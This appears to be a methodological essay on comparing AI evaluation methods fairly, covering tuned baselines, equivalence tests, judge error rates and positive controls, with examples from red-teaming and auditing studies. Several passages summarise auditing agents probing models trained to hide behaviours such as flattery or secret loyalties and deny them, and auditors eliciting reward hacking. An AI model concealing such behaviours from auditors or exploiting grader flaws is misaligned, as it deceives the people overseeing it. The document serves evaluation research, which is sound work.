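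Judges of dangerous behaviour often have far fewer labels to learn from. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced a tool that generates tests for a behaviour the user describes. They compared 11 judge models on 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with their scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. They say this is probably partly because they had refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes. The other nine models were tested with prompts that hadn't been tuned for them. The sample is also small, so the approximate 95% intervals are wide, at 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet. Forty labels are too few to choose reliably among dozens of similar configurations.

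### Auditing agents and ordinary chat

For an auditing agent such as Petri, the natural baseline is the same auditor model with ordinary chat access and plain instructions, tuned with as much effort as the new tool. No published comparison of this kind seems to exist for Petri, Bloom or similar tools, but some studies include an untuned version of the baseline.

The closest study is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and taught them not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools, and it could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation.

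| What the agent could use | Behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three special sampling tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a batch version of one of those tools | 51.6–58.0% |

The sampling tools get text from the target in ways that ordinary chat does not allow. In the batch versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and the agent receives all the replies. The tools did not help without batching, so the batch versions may have succeeded mainly because of the number and variety of inputs. The experiment did not test this, because it had no batch version of ordinary chat.

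The budgets were also unequal, because the 25,000-token limit excluded tool output, and a single batch could return up to 12,800 tokens of replies. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools on 12 of the targets, covering six of the 14 behaviours. They apparently did no similar work on the chat-only agent's instructions. Those six behaviours also count towards the final results.

The advantage depended on how the targets had learned their behaviours. The best batch tool, which prompts the target to continue plain text, identified 87% and 83% of behaviours in the two groups of targets trained on documents. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

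The agent scored lower with Petri's transcripts even though it had more information. It could read the 50 most suspicious of the roughly 318 conversations Petri had held with each target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as chat-only agents, and they often pursued Petri's false leads. But the result depends on which behaviours are tested. With Petri's transcripts, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it detected an animal-welfare bias in only 37, compared with 60. Petri also used its default scenarios, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so this did not test a well-tuned Petri.

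### A paragraph that did most of the work

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether extra material helps Petri's auditor bring out bad behaviour. Every auditor had 60 turns. Some could look at a real codebase, and others could read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. The table gives the average score for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Three judge models scored about 20 audits in each case on a scale from 1 to 10.

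| Auditor and target | Default Petri | With codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Slater and colleagues found that giving auditors only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark produced most of the large increase that had seemed to come from transcripts. The auditors with transcripts had also received this abstract. As with the single rules that Zeng and colleagues gave to unevolved agents, a short piece of text gave most of the improvement of a more elaborate method. Anyone comparing a new auditing tool with default Petri should therefore first try improving Petri's description of the behaviour.

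The benefit of the transcripts did not carry over to another set of reward-hacking instructions, and neither the transcripts nor the codebase had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. The results also depended on the grader. With the second set of instructions, a library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but no effect was significant with a yes-or-no grader. Nobody tuned the default auditor or the two alternatives, so the study shows how much Petri's results depend on its setup, but not which setup is best.

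### What the other comparisons can show

Many auditing tools are tested without comparison to another auditor. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a red-teaming agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on a set of ten behaviours from the same project. For nine of them, Bloom gave clearly higher scores to models with the behaviour than to normal models. Bloom's higher count does not show that it is the better auditor, because it starts with a description of the behaviour and only has to measure it.

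Changing the model that runs an audit can affect the results as much as changing the tool. In Bloom's test for one behaviour, growing enthusiasm over a conversation, the scores of models with and without the behaviour differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about 6 when other models did. A comparison of two tools should therefore run both on the same model, or on several.

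Ablations can show which part of an upgrade works. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tested rewritten scenarios and a filter for unrealistic auditor messages. On Claude targets, the median reduction in signs that the target knew it was in a test was 21.7% with the new scenarios alone, 37.2% with the filter alone, and 47.3% with both. However, the developers had repeatedly checked this same measure while revising Petri, and they compared the result only with the earlier scenarios and no filter. A plain instruction to be realistic, revised with equal care, might have achieved some of the same reduction.

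A comparison is fairer when the rival tool gets some of the same advantages. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, gave Petri their own tasks and instructions and a stronger model. Their specially trained auditor still had a large lead, although the test environments also differed.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple baseline with a more elaborate method on a related task, finding how two models' behaviour differs. In the simple baseline, a language model lists differences between pairs of responses, then groups and summarises them. The more elaborate method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, and looks for features that appear more often in one model's responses. Kempf and colleagues improved both methods, gave them the same 1,000 prompts and tested the proposed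 differences on 500 new prompts.

Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally accurate, and their findings applied to a similar share of responses. The baseline described behaviour in more general terms, such as "uses tables", while the autoencoder method pointed to the characters that make up a table. Only the baseline detected that one model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Kempf and colleagues did not report equal tuning budgets or set an equivalence margin, so they did not formally test whether the methods were equivalent. In one pair, both methods missed the planted difference, a tendency to assume that the user is a woman, because it hardly ever appeared in the responses.

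## When does a finding of no difference tell us nothing?

A tie between a new method and a tuned baseline is informative only if the comparison could have revealed a difference. Drug researchers call this property assay sensitivity, which *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* defines as "the ability of a study to distinguish between active and inactive treatment". Suppose a trial compares a new painkiller with a standard one, and pain falls by the same amount in both groups. Both drugs may work, or neither may work in these patients, whose pain would have faded anyway. One drug may also be better, but the trial missed the difference because many patients skipped doses.

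ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) is a guideline for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. It accepts non-inferiority to a standard drug as evidence that a new drug works only if the trial could have distinguished effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones. Comparing the two drugs cannot establish this on its own, so one design in the guideline adds a placebo group. If the standard drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug, and a tie between the new drug and the standard one is much stronger evidence that the new drug works.

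A trial can lack assay sensitivity even if it is large. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists this problem separately from lack of power, which comes from having too few participants. Recruiting more patients narrows the confidence interval, but the trial still can't distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one if all the patients would have recovered without treatment.

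If two attacks each succeed on 30% of goals, both may be strong, or both may be no better than sending the plain request the same number of times, which is the nearest thing to a placebo in red teaming. The judge may also make so many mistakes that almost any two attacks would get similar scores. An equivalence test such as TOST (two one-sided tests) cannot distinguish these cases, because it checks only whether the confidence interval for the difference fits inside the equivalence margin.

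### Targets that always or never fail

Methods have little room to differ when nearly every attempt succeeds (a ceiling effect) or nearly none does (a floor effect). In the comparison by He and colleagues, the rewriting attack succeeded on an average of 98.7% of one set of requests to older models, so no other attack could have beaten it there by more than 1.3 percentage points. Repeated sampling succeeded on 7.0% of requests to three newer models, so an attack that never succeeded would have trailed it by only 7 points.

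These effects can occur even when the average score is near the middle of the scale. Suppose two attacks are tested on 200 goals. Both always succeed on 120 of them and always fail on 70, so only ten goals can separate the attacks. The new attack succeeds on eight of those ten and the baseline on four, with three in common. That is twice as many successes, but the overall scores are 64% and 62%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 4 points, so the two attacks pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

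The test is correct for goals like these, but the result may not apply to a target on which attacks can achieve more goals. Adding goals that every attack achieves also narrows the interval, which makes equivalence easier to show.

A pilot study can find goals that attacks achieve only some of the time. It should use a third attack rather than either of the two being compared. If the pilot used the baseline and the experimenter dropped every goal it always achieved, the final test would leave out goals on which the baseline might have beaten the new method.

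### Too few prompts and too wide a margin

Small samples are common in safety research. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, 2025) found that popular sets of harmful prompts typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often test on only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If two attacks each succeed on 75 prompts from separate sets of 150, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval for the true difference runs from −9.5 to +9.5 percentage points.

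Medical researchers have claimed equivalence from even less data. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* reports that in the review by Greene and colleagues, a quarter of the studies had 20 or fewer patients per group, and only a third had calculated their sample size in advance. With 20 patients per group and a recovery rate of 50% in each, the 90% confidence interval extends 26 percentage points either side of the measured difference.

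A wide margin can make such a study look conclusive. Suppose a new attack's reported gain is 10 points, and the retest uses 10 points as its margin. The exact tie on 150 prompts would then count as a finding of no difference, even though the new attack could still be 9.5 points better, nearly the whole claimed gain.

### A tax agent 6.5 points behind

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, August 2026), a pilot study, shows how to report an uncertain result. It tested whether several agents with narrow roles work out sales tax on cross-border transactions better than one agent does. Each system attempted 40 invented cases five times each, and a fixed set of rules supplied the right answers.

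A two-agent system got 83.0% right and a tuned single agent got 75.5%. But the two-agent system also used more tokens, about 14,600 per case compared with 11,900. Santos therefore retuned the single agent to use a similar number, with longer instructions, worked examples and space for intermediate reasoning. The retuned agent used about 13,200 tokens per case and scored 76.5%, 6.5 points behind the two-agent system, with a 95% interval from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 ahead.

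Santos decided before seeing any results that if the difference was not significant and the interval included zero, the paper would report that the two-agent system's advantage was consistent with its larger token budget. Both conditions were met, and Santos describes the result as "an inconclusive finding, not a null". This is right, because the result is also consistent with a real advantage for two agents. If the true gap were 6.5 points, a study of this size would still produce an interval that includes zero about three times in four.

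Santos recommends about 90 cases for a follow-up, enough to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. But the budget-matched gap was only 0.2 standard deviations, which would take about 200 cases to detect with 80% power. Showing that the two systems are equivalent within 5 points would take about 360 cases, even if they were exactly equal.

The 40 cases were enough to detect large effects, but not to reliably detect differences as small as 6.5 points. In another part of the study, Santos replaced one intermediate result in each case with a plausible but wrong one, and the two-agent system's accuracy fell by 48.5 points (95% interval 32.5 to 64.0). Floor and ceiling effects were unlikely to be severe, since the systems in the main comparison scored between 72% and 83%.

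### When the baseline's search fails

The first budget-matched runs in the same pilot were invalid because the tuning step had not run and the software had silently given the "retuned" agent its old prompt. Santos found the mistake, tuned the agent, repeated the runs, and changed the software to stop with an error if this happened again.

If nobody had noticed, the old and "retuned" agents would have scored about the same, and it would have been natural to conclude that the single agent had reached its limit. Such a false null favours the new method, because the baseline appears to have been tuned. The search by Nguyen and colleagues that returned its original agent unchanged after 64 attempts could mislead a reader in the same way. If the search fails for both methods, a tie shows only that they perform about equally at their default settings.

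A search can also run properly and still be too limited. Santos tuned the single agent on eight cases, none of which included a tax-exempt item. About a fifth of the items in the final test were exempt. The extra tokens raised the agent's accuracy by only 1 point, but a broader search might have closed more of the gap.

Small coding errors can weaken either method without stopping it from running. Beyer and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on Llama 2 7B with and without a formatting error involving an invisible space. The correct version succeeded on 91% of 100 prompts and the faulty one on 63%, a difference far too large to be chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, five reasonable ways of setting up the same attack gave success rates from 71% to 85%, though chance may explain some of that range, since each setup was tested on only 100 prompts. An error like the formatting one in the code for a new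 attack could cancel a real advantage and produce a tie.

### How judge errors shrink a gap

A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some real successes and counts some failures as successes. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it counts. Let α be the true success rate. For one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

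measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Rearranging gives FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. If the judge has the same error rates for both methods, the first term cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, true success rates of 50% and 40% are measured as 55% and 50%, so a 10-point gap appears as 5 points. If the TPR and FPR were equal, the judge's verdicts would carry no information about success, and any measured difference would be due to chance.

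With the same judge, showing that the measured difference is below 5 points shows only that the true difference is below 10. To rule out a true difference of 5 points or more, the equivalence margin for measured scores has to be 2.5 points. That takes four times as many items, or about 6,850 per method when measured success rates are near 50%.

A grader flaw that both methods exploit has a similar effect, because it raises the false positive rate towards the true positive rate. The two methods can then tie by exploiting the flaw equally well, as with the grader shortcuts that Zeng and colleagues reproduced by adding a single rule.

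Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses and its mistakes are independent, then over 50 attempts it will accept at least one response for 64% of the goals on which every attempt failed. Even if it never misses a real success, the factor TPR − FPR for a whole goal is then only 0.36, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.6. This is a ceiling effect caused by the judge. It also makes attacks that use many attempts look better than they are, relative to attacks that use one. Beyer and colleagues recommend accounting for the false-positive rate when testing for significance.

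### When the judge treats two methods differently

Error rates that differ between methods can create a gap or hide one. Each pair of error rates in the table gives the TPR first, then the FPR.

| Effect | True success, new method and baseline | Judge's rates for new method | Judge's rates for baseline | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks a gap | 50% and 40% | 80%, 30% | 80%, 30% | 55% and 50% |
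| Creates a gap | 50% and 50% | 90%, 30% | 76%, 16% | 60% and 46% |
| Hides a gap | 50% and 40% | 80%, 10% | 75%, 25% | 45% and 45% |

The measured rates in the second row come from an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, who compare two target models rather than two attacks. The judge is right about 80% of the responses in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. In the third row, a larger sample would not break the tie and would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

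Judges' error rates are likely to differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues showing that common judges misclassify some hallucinated responses as successes. Attacks that add meaningless text to a prompt may produce more of these responses and so have more failures counted as successes.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. One judge applied a stricter definition of success, so it usually gave lower scores. But the gap varied by attack, reaching 25 points for some, so changing the judge can change which attack appears better. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate.

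Another of their examples does include human labels. OpenAI researchers compared how well o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks on 313 harmful prompts. Reading the results from a chart, Beyer and colleagues estimated that the automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of prompts and Sonnet on 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. The human labels gave 92% and 90%, with a p-value of about 0.38. If the human labels are right, the judge's errors created most of the apparent gap. Even so, the 90% interval for the difference in human-labelled scores runs from about −1.8 to 5.8 points, so the result would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

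### Planting a known effect

A positive control is a known difference that researchers build into a study to check that the study can detect it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) used several to test an audit for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The audit compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions that have the same answers. A model that has memorised the original wording should do better on the originals.

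They audited five open-weight models on 200 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), and found no sign of contamination in any of the ten cases. They would claim contamination only if the interval for the accuracy gap excluded zero and a second, wider interval did too. The wider interval allowed for the possibility that rewriting makes a question harder, an effect they estimated from 60 mathematics and 40 science questions that had never been public.

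To find out how informative these null findings were, they added artificial advantages of known size to the recorded results and reran the analysis thousands of times.

| Planted advantage | GSM8K: first condition only | GSM8K: full rule | ARC: first condition only | ARC: full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 84% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 100% | 34% |
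| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% | 64% |

The full rule raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits with no planted advantage. But it misses a 10-point advantage about nine times in ten or more, so its ten findings of no difference can rule out only very large effects. Smaller audits miss even more. With 100 questions, the analysis switches to a more cautious interval, and even the first condition alone detected a 20-point advantage in at most 4% of audits.

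These simulations assume that a contaminated model does better only on the original wording. Opoku and Banahene tested that assumption on real models by training four small ones on 100 of the GSM8K questions and keeping the other 100 for comparison. They repeated the training four times per model. Relative to the comparison questions, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25.2 points. Accuracy on rewritten versions the models had never seen rose by 19.2 points. The audit measures only the difference, 6.0 points, so it misses about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). For one model, leaking the questions raised accuracy on them by 18.0 points, but the gap the audit measures was −3.3 points, in the opposite direction from contamination.

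The ARC version was even less sensitive to one kind of leak. Training on each question and its correct answer raised accuracy by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the rewritten ones, a gap of −2. The rewritten questions kept the original answer options, so a memorised answer worked equally well on both. The 49-point gain may understate the effect of the leak, because the trained model got every leaked question right and could not score higher.

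An earlier ARC experiment shows that a positive control can fail. The training examples gave each answer as a letter, but the scoring method ranked the full text of the options. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by 4 on the others. Opoku and Banahene had decided in advance to interpret the experiment only if the leak produced a relative gain of at least 5 points, so they drew no conclusion from it about the audit. They then changed the format of the training examples and got the 49-point gain. They acknowledge that this second attempt broke their own rule against further ARC studies, but the large change in the result supports their explanation of the failure.

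All of these models were small, and the leaks were deliberate and concentrated, so the 76% figure may not apply to large models with ordinary training data. The experiments still show why a planted effect has to resemble the real one. In a red-teaming comparison, adding ten successes to the recorded results tests only the statistical analysis. Running a weakened version of the baseline also tests whether the goals and the judge can reveal a difference between attacks.

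### Checks to run before believing a tie

The first two checks use existing records, and the others need new labels or runs.

1. Count the goals on which the methods could differ. If nearly all goals are always achieved or never achieved, repeat the comparison on goals or targets of intermediate difficulty.

2. Confirm that the baseline's search worked. The log should show how many trials finished and whether the chosen settings differ from the defaults. If tuning brought no gain on fresh items, restart the search from settings known to be bad. A search that cannot improve on those has probably failed.

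3. Label a random sample of responses from each method by hand, without knowing which method produced them. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for a new attack or defence. This is enough to catch a badly broken judge but not to measure its error rates precisely. If 50 of the 100 are real failures and the judge accepts 30% of them, the 95% interval for its FPR is about 13 points either side. Estimating the difference in FPR between two methods to within 5 points takes about 650 failures from each.

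4. Recalculate the margin using the judge's estimated error rates. If TPR − FPR is 0.5, a measured margin of 5 points is a true margin of 10. If the error rates seem to differ between methods, correct each method's score first, using α = (measured ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), and include the uncertainty in the error rates in the final interval.

5. Add a third method that should lose by about the equivalence margin. This could be the tuned baseline with fewer attempts, if earlier data show how much success those attempts add. It should face the same goals and judge as the other two. If the study cannot distinguish it from the full baseline, a tie between the full baseline and the new method is inconclusive. Plain requests, sent equally often, are a useful further comparison because they show whether either attack adds anything to repetition.

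## When does matching budgets answer the wrong question?

A comparison can pass all of these checks and still fail to test the claim someone wants to make. The experimenter may have defined the baseline so broadly that it was guaranteed to at least match the new method. Or the average score may leave out what a developer cares about, such as how much work the tuning took, which failures each method found, or whether the settings will work on a later model.

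### A baseline that contains the new method

Choi and colleagues argued in 2019 that some comparisons of optimizers have a known answer if tuning goes on long enough. Suppose every setting of a method M is also available, at least approximately, as a setting of a more general method G. Then

best quality in G ≥ best quality in M,

because a search through G can always pick M's best setting.

Adam contains SGD with momentum in this way, which is why the two behaved alike when Cooper and colleagues searched large values of ε. Momentum moves each weight by γm, where γ is the learning rate and m is a running average of recent gradients. Apart from a correction that fades early in training, Adam moves it by

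η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is Adam's learning rate and v is a running average of squared gradients. If η equals γε, the step becomes γm × ε/(√v + ε), which approaches γm as ε grows. With ε at 1, and √v at 0.01 for one weight and 0.001 for another, the extra factor is 0.990 for the first and 0.999 for the second. The two optimizers then take almost the same steps.

A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than tuned momentum. If it does, the search stopped too early or its ranges left out large values of ε. But a tie isn't evidence that momentum was a bad idea, because the search may have chosen settings that make Adam behave like momentum.

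The guarantee holds only for unlimited tuning, and real searches can fall well short of that. Teja S and colleagues found that, at large budgets, Adam with all four settings tuned was still 2–3% behind Adam with only its learning rate tuned, although the first search space includes the second. They also object that Choi and colleagues chose search ranges separately for each problem, which assumes knowledge that someone new to the problem would not have.

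Prompt searches raise the same difficulty, because a tuner that can write any instruction could write most methods that consist of a prompt. In an invented example, a new judge answers six yes-or-no questions about each response and counts the yeses. It agrees with people on 78% of items, compared with 70% for a plain scoring prompt. After 200 trials, a prompt optimizer has rewritten the plain prompt as a list of specific questions, and it also reaches 78%. The tie shows that a team with a good optimizer could have matched the new judge without knowing about it. The questions themselves are probably still useful, since the search probably kept them because they improved agreement.

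The experimenter should therefore decide before the search which changes the tuner may make to the baseline. To test whether the idea helps, the tuner might be free to reword the criteria, add examples and change the scale, but not to split the judgement into separate questions. The tuner should be free to write anything if the aim is to test whether ordinary tuning makes the new method unnecessary. A team with enough resources can run both baselines. Somebody who hasn't seen the scores should then read the winning prompts to check whether the restricted search introduced the idea in different words.

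A very narrow search space can test one rival explanation for a gain. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied whether prompt optimizers help a classifier on the group where it does worst. An optimized prompt might only make the model readier to answer "yes", so they wrote eleven versions of the starting prompt that differed only in the rule for unsure cases. On a test of toxic comments in six languages, one optimized prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points, with toxic and harmless comments weighted equally. Changing only the rule for unsure cases achieved less than this, so readiness to answer "yes" does not alone explain the gain.

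### Good results without tuning

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 55% of goals at its default settings, while the baseline needs 100 tuning trials to rise from 40% to 55%. They tie when both get a budget of 100 trials. A developer who tests one model a year may not mind the extra tuning, but one who tests a new version every week has to run 100 trials each time or accept a 40% success rate.

Teja S and colleagues want comparisons to include small tuning budgets, as a budget curve does. A short search favours methods such as Adam, which work well across a wide range of settings. But ease of tuning is not enough on its own, because an optimizer that performs equally poorly at every setting needs no tuning.

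*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) compared optimizers at budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them, so good defaults can save a team a lot of work.

The objection to comparing methods at "zero budget" is that their default settings are the result of earlier tuning. If the inventor ran 1,000 trials to choose the defaults, the method looks easy to use because someone has already done the hard part. Whether those trials should count depends on how widely the defaults work. If they work for 500 later targets, the tuning averages two trials per target and users benefit. If they work only for the model on which the inventor chose them, every user has to repeat the tuning.

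To find out what kind of advantage a new method has, researchers can run it and the baseline at their defaults on targets that neither inventor used, then again with, say, five and 100 tuning trials each. If the new method leads at zero and five trials but ties at 100, its advantage is that it needs less tuning.

A comparison at default settings is useful if the paper labels it clearly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares six prompt optimizers in their recommended configurations and states that the results reflect "out-of-the-box behavior" rather than performance under equal compute or separate tuning. Such results help a reader choose a tool, but they cannot show which search idea is best.

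### Equal averages, different faults

An average score counts how many faults a method finds but not which ones. Suppose a team plants 100 faults in a system and gets these results:

| Runs | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Baseline once | 60 |
| New method once | 60 |
| Baseline twice | 62 |
| Baseline once and new method once | 85 |

If all runs use the same resources, the last two rows have equal budgets, and using the new method for the second run finds 23 more faults. Yet the two methods' average scores are identical. A larger study would not help. With 10,000 faults in the same proportions, the 90% interval for the difference in averages would extend about 1.2 points either side of zero, so the methods would easily pass an equivalence test.

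Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out why this happens. Let a be the chance that one run of method A misses a particular fault, and b the same for method B. Both vary from fault to fault. If separate runs are independent for any given fault, the average shares missed are

two runs of A: E[a²] = E[a]² + Var(a)

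one run of each: E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The variance appears because a fault that A missed once is probably hard for A, so a second run will probably miss it too. The covariance is negative if the faults that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

In the example, each method misses 40% of faults, so the product of their miss rates is 16%. If the counts are typical, two baseline runs miss 38%, so the variance is 0.22. The maximum is 0.24, for a method that always finds the same 60 faults. One run of each method misses 15%, so the covariance is only −0.01. The new method therefore doesn't have to specialise in faults the baseline tends to miss, as long as its misses are unrelated to the baseline's. Because a variance cannot be negative, two runs of the new method would miss at least 16% on average, so the mixed pair beats that too.

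Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two runs of method A do as well as two runs of method B, one run of each does better than either pair, unless both methods have the same chance of missing each fault. They illustrated this with an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two simulated railway-signalling programs and 36 tested how the programs behaved. Each program had eight planted faults. One fault was missed by 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

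| Procedure | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reading | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Reading was better than testing on average, but replacing the second reading with a test still reduced the share of faults missed. The figures for pairs were calculated from individual results, and 16 faults is a small sample. However, Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, found much the same with 47 students and three techniques, which were about equally effective alone and much more effective together.

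In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several security tools on 108 known vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Snyk Code, a conventional scanner, found 89, and Claude Code's review command with the model Opus 5 found 85. The scanner found 16 that the AI reviewer missed, and the AI reviewer found 12 that the scanner missed, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.57). Together they found 101. Running the scanner again would have added nothing, because its output was identical in three runs. The AI reviewer had only one run in this configuration, so it is unknown what a second would have added.

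How much the scanner added depended on the AI reviewer's prompt. Claude Code's review command instructs the model to ignore one class of vulnerability and to report two others only when extremely confident. Tal and colleagues, who all work for the scanner's maker, replaced this command with a general audit prompt and repeated the test on 19 of the applications. The AI reviewer now found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, the scanner found 87, and together they found 98, so the scanner added 5 instead of 16. A coverage comparison needs a tuned baseline too, since the baseline's prompt may have excluded the faults that only the new method finds.

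A tuned-baseline control should also give the baseline as many runs as the method being tested. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) compares union coverage, the set of distinct failures found across several runs, with the best single run. Some of the gap between them comes from running more tests.

A list of known faults can favour methods that test for the kinds of faults people have already found. *FaultLens* (2026) addresses this by hiding whole families of faults while it chooses its tests. With 32 tests, choosing those that caught the most known faults covered 84.6% of the hidden families' faults on average. A hybrid that also favoured varied tests covered 94.9%.

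### Showing that a failure exists

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" that a system can fail in a certain way. One confirmed failure is enough for that, however many attempts or tuning trials it took. If a new attack reveals a previously unknown failure, the discovery is just as valuable even if the attack only ties the baseline's average success rate. Matching budgets matters again if the attack's inventor claims that the baseline could not have found the failure, because testing that claim requires giving the baseline the same resources to look for it.

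For this purpose, a study should count distinct confirmed failures and consider how serious they are. Littlewood and colleagues note that a procedure can be very good at finding minor faults and still do little for reliability. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends reporting coverage beside the attack success rate, because the defence that lowers the rate most does not always remove the most distinct vulnerabilities. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one improved red-teaming agent found five successful attacks of a single type, while three different simple agents together found two attacks, each of a different type. These findings are too few to show which approach is better in general.

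Finding no failures is much weaker evidence than finding one. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, but only for attempts of the same kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited resources or access, and that results depend on the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools. If two attacks both find nothing, they are tied, but the target may still be vulnerable to a third.

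### Moving to a new target

Developers often use settings tuned on one model to test the next. Marchenko and Somov tuned prompts on Gemma 3 12B and found four that significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group. None of the four gains held when they used the same prompts on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. One prompt significantly reduced accuracy on both models, and another did so on GPT-4o mini. Selection optimism could explain gains that shrink to zero on a new model, but not significant losses, so the search had probably fitted these prompts to Gemma.

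Other studies found milder effects. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts tuned for each of 11 models and tested them on the other ten, where accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped two other models, but generally by less.

Transfer can also be a strength of a new method. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested an optimizer for models that read images. Prompts it had tuned on three other models beat a rival optimizer's prompt on a fourth model by 1.2 to 2.8 points, even though the rival had tuned on that fourth model. Retuning still helped. The new optimizer averaged 75.0% when it tuned on the fourth model, compared with 71.5% to 73.1% for the transferred prompts.

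A tie on one target can therefore hide a large difference on the next, as in this invented example:

| Method | Tuned and tested on model A | Tuned on A, tested on B | Retuned and tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Baseline | 55% | 35% | 54% |

A developer who retunes for every model could use either attack, but one who has too little access to model B for tuning should choose the new attack. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. Both methods need the same treatment in such a test, because comparing a new attack retuned on B with a baseline carried over from A would compare a direct attack with a transfer attack. The test should also include several new targets, because a single one cannot show whether a drop is typical.

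### Choosing a design

Each claim needs its own comparison:

| Question | What the baseline gets | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new idea help? | A search space that excludes the idea | Scores on held-out items at equal budgets |
| Could ordinary tuning replace the method? | A search space that may include the idea | Scores on held-out items at equal budgets |
| Does the method save tuning work? | Its defaults, then a few trials, then many | Scores at each budget, on targets new to both methods |
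| Does it find failures that the baseline misses? | A second run | Distinct failures from two baseline runs and from one run of each method |
| Do its tuned settings keep working? | Settings frozen after tuning on an earlier target | Scores on several new targets |
| Is it better for a team that always retunes? | An equal tuning budget on each new target | Scores on several new targets after retuning |

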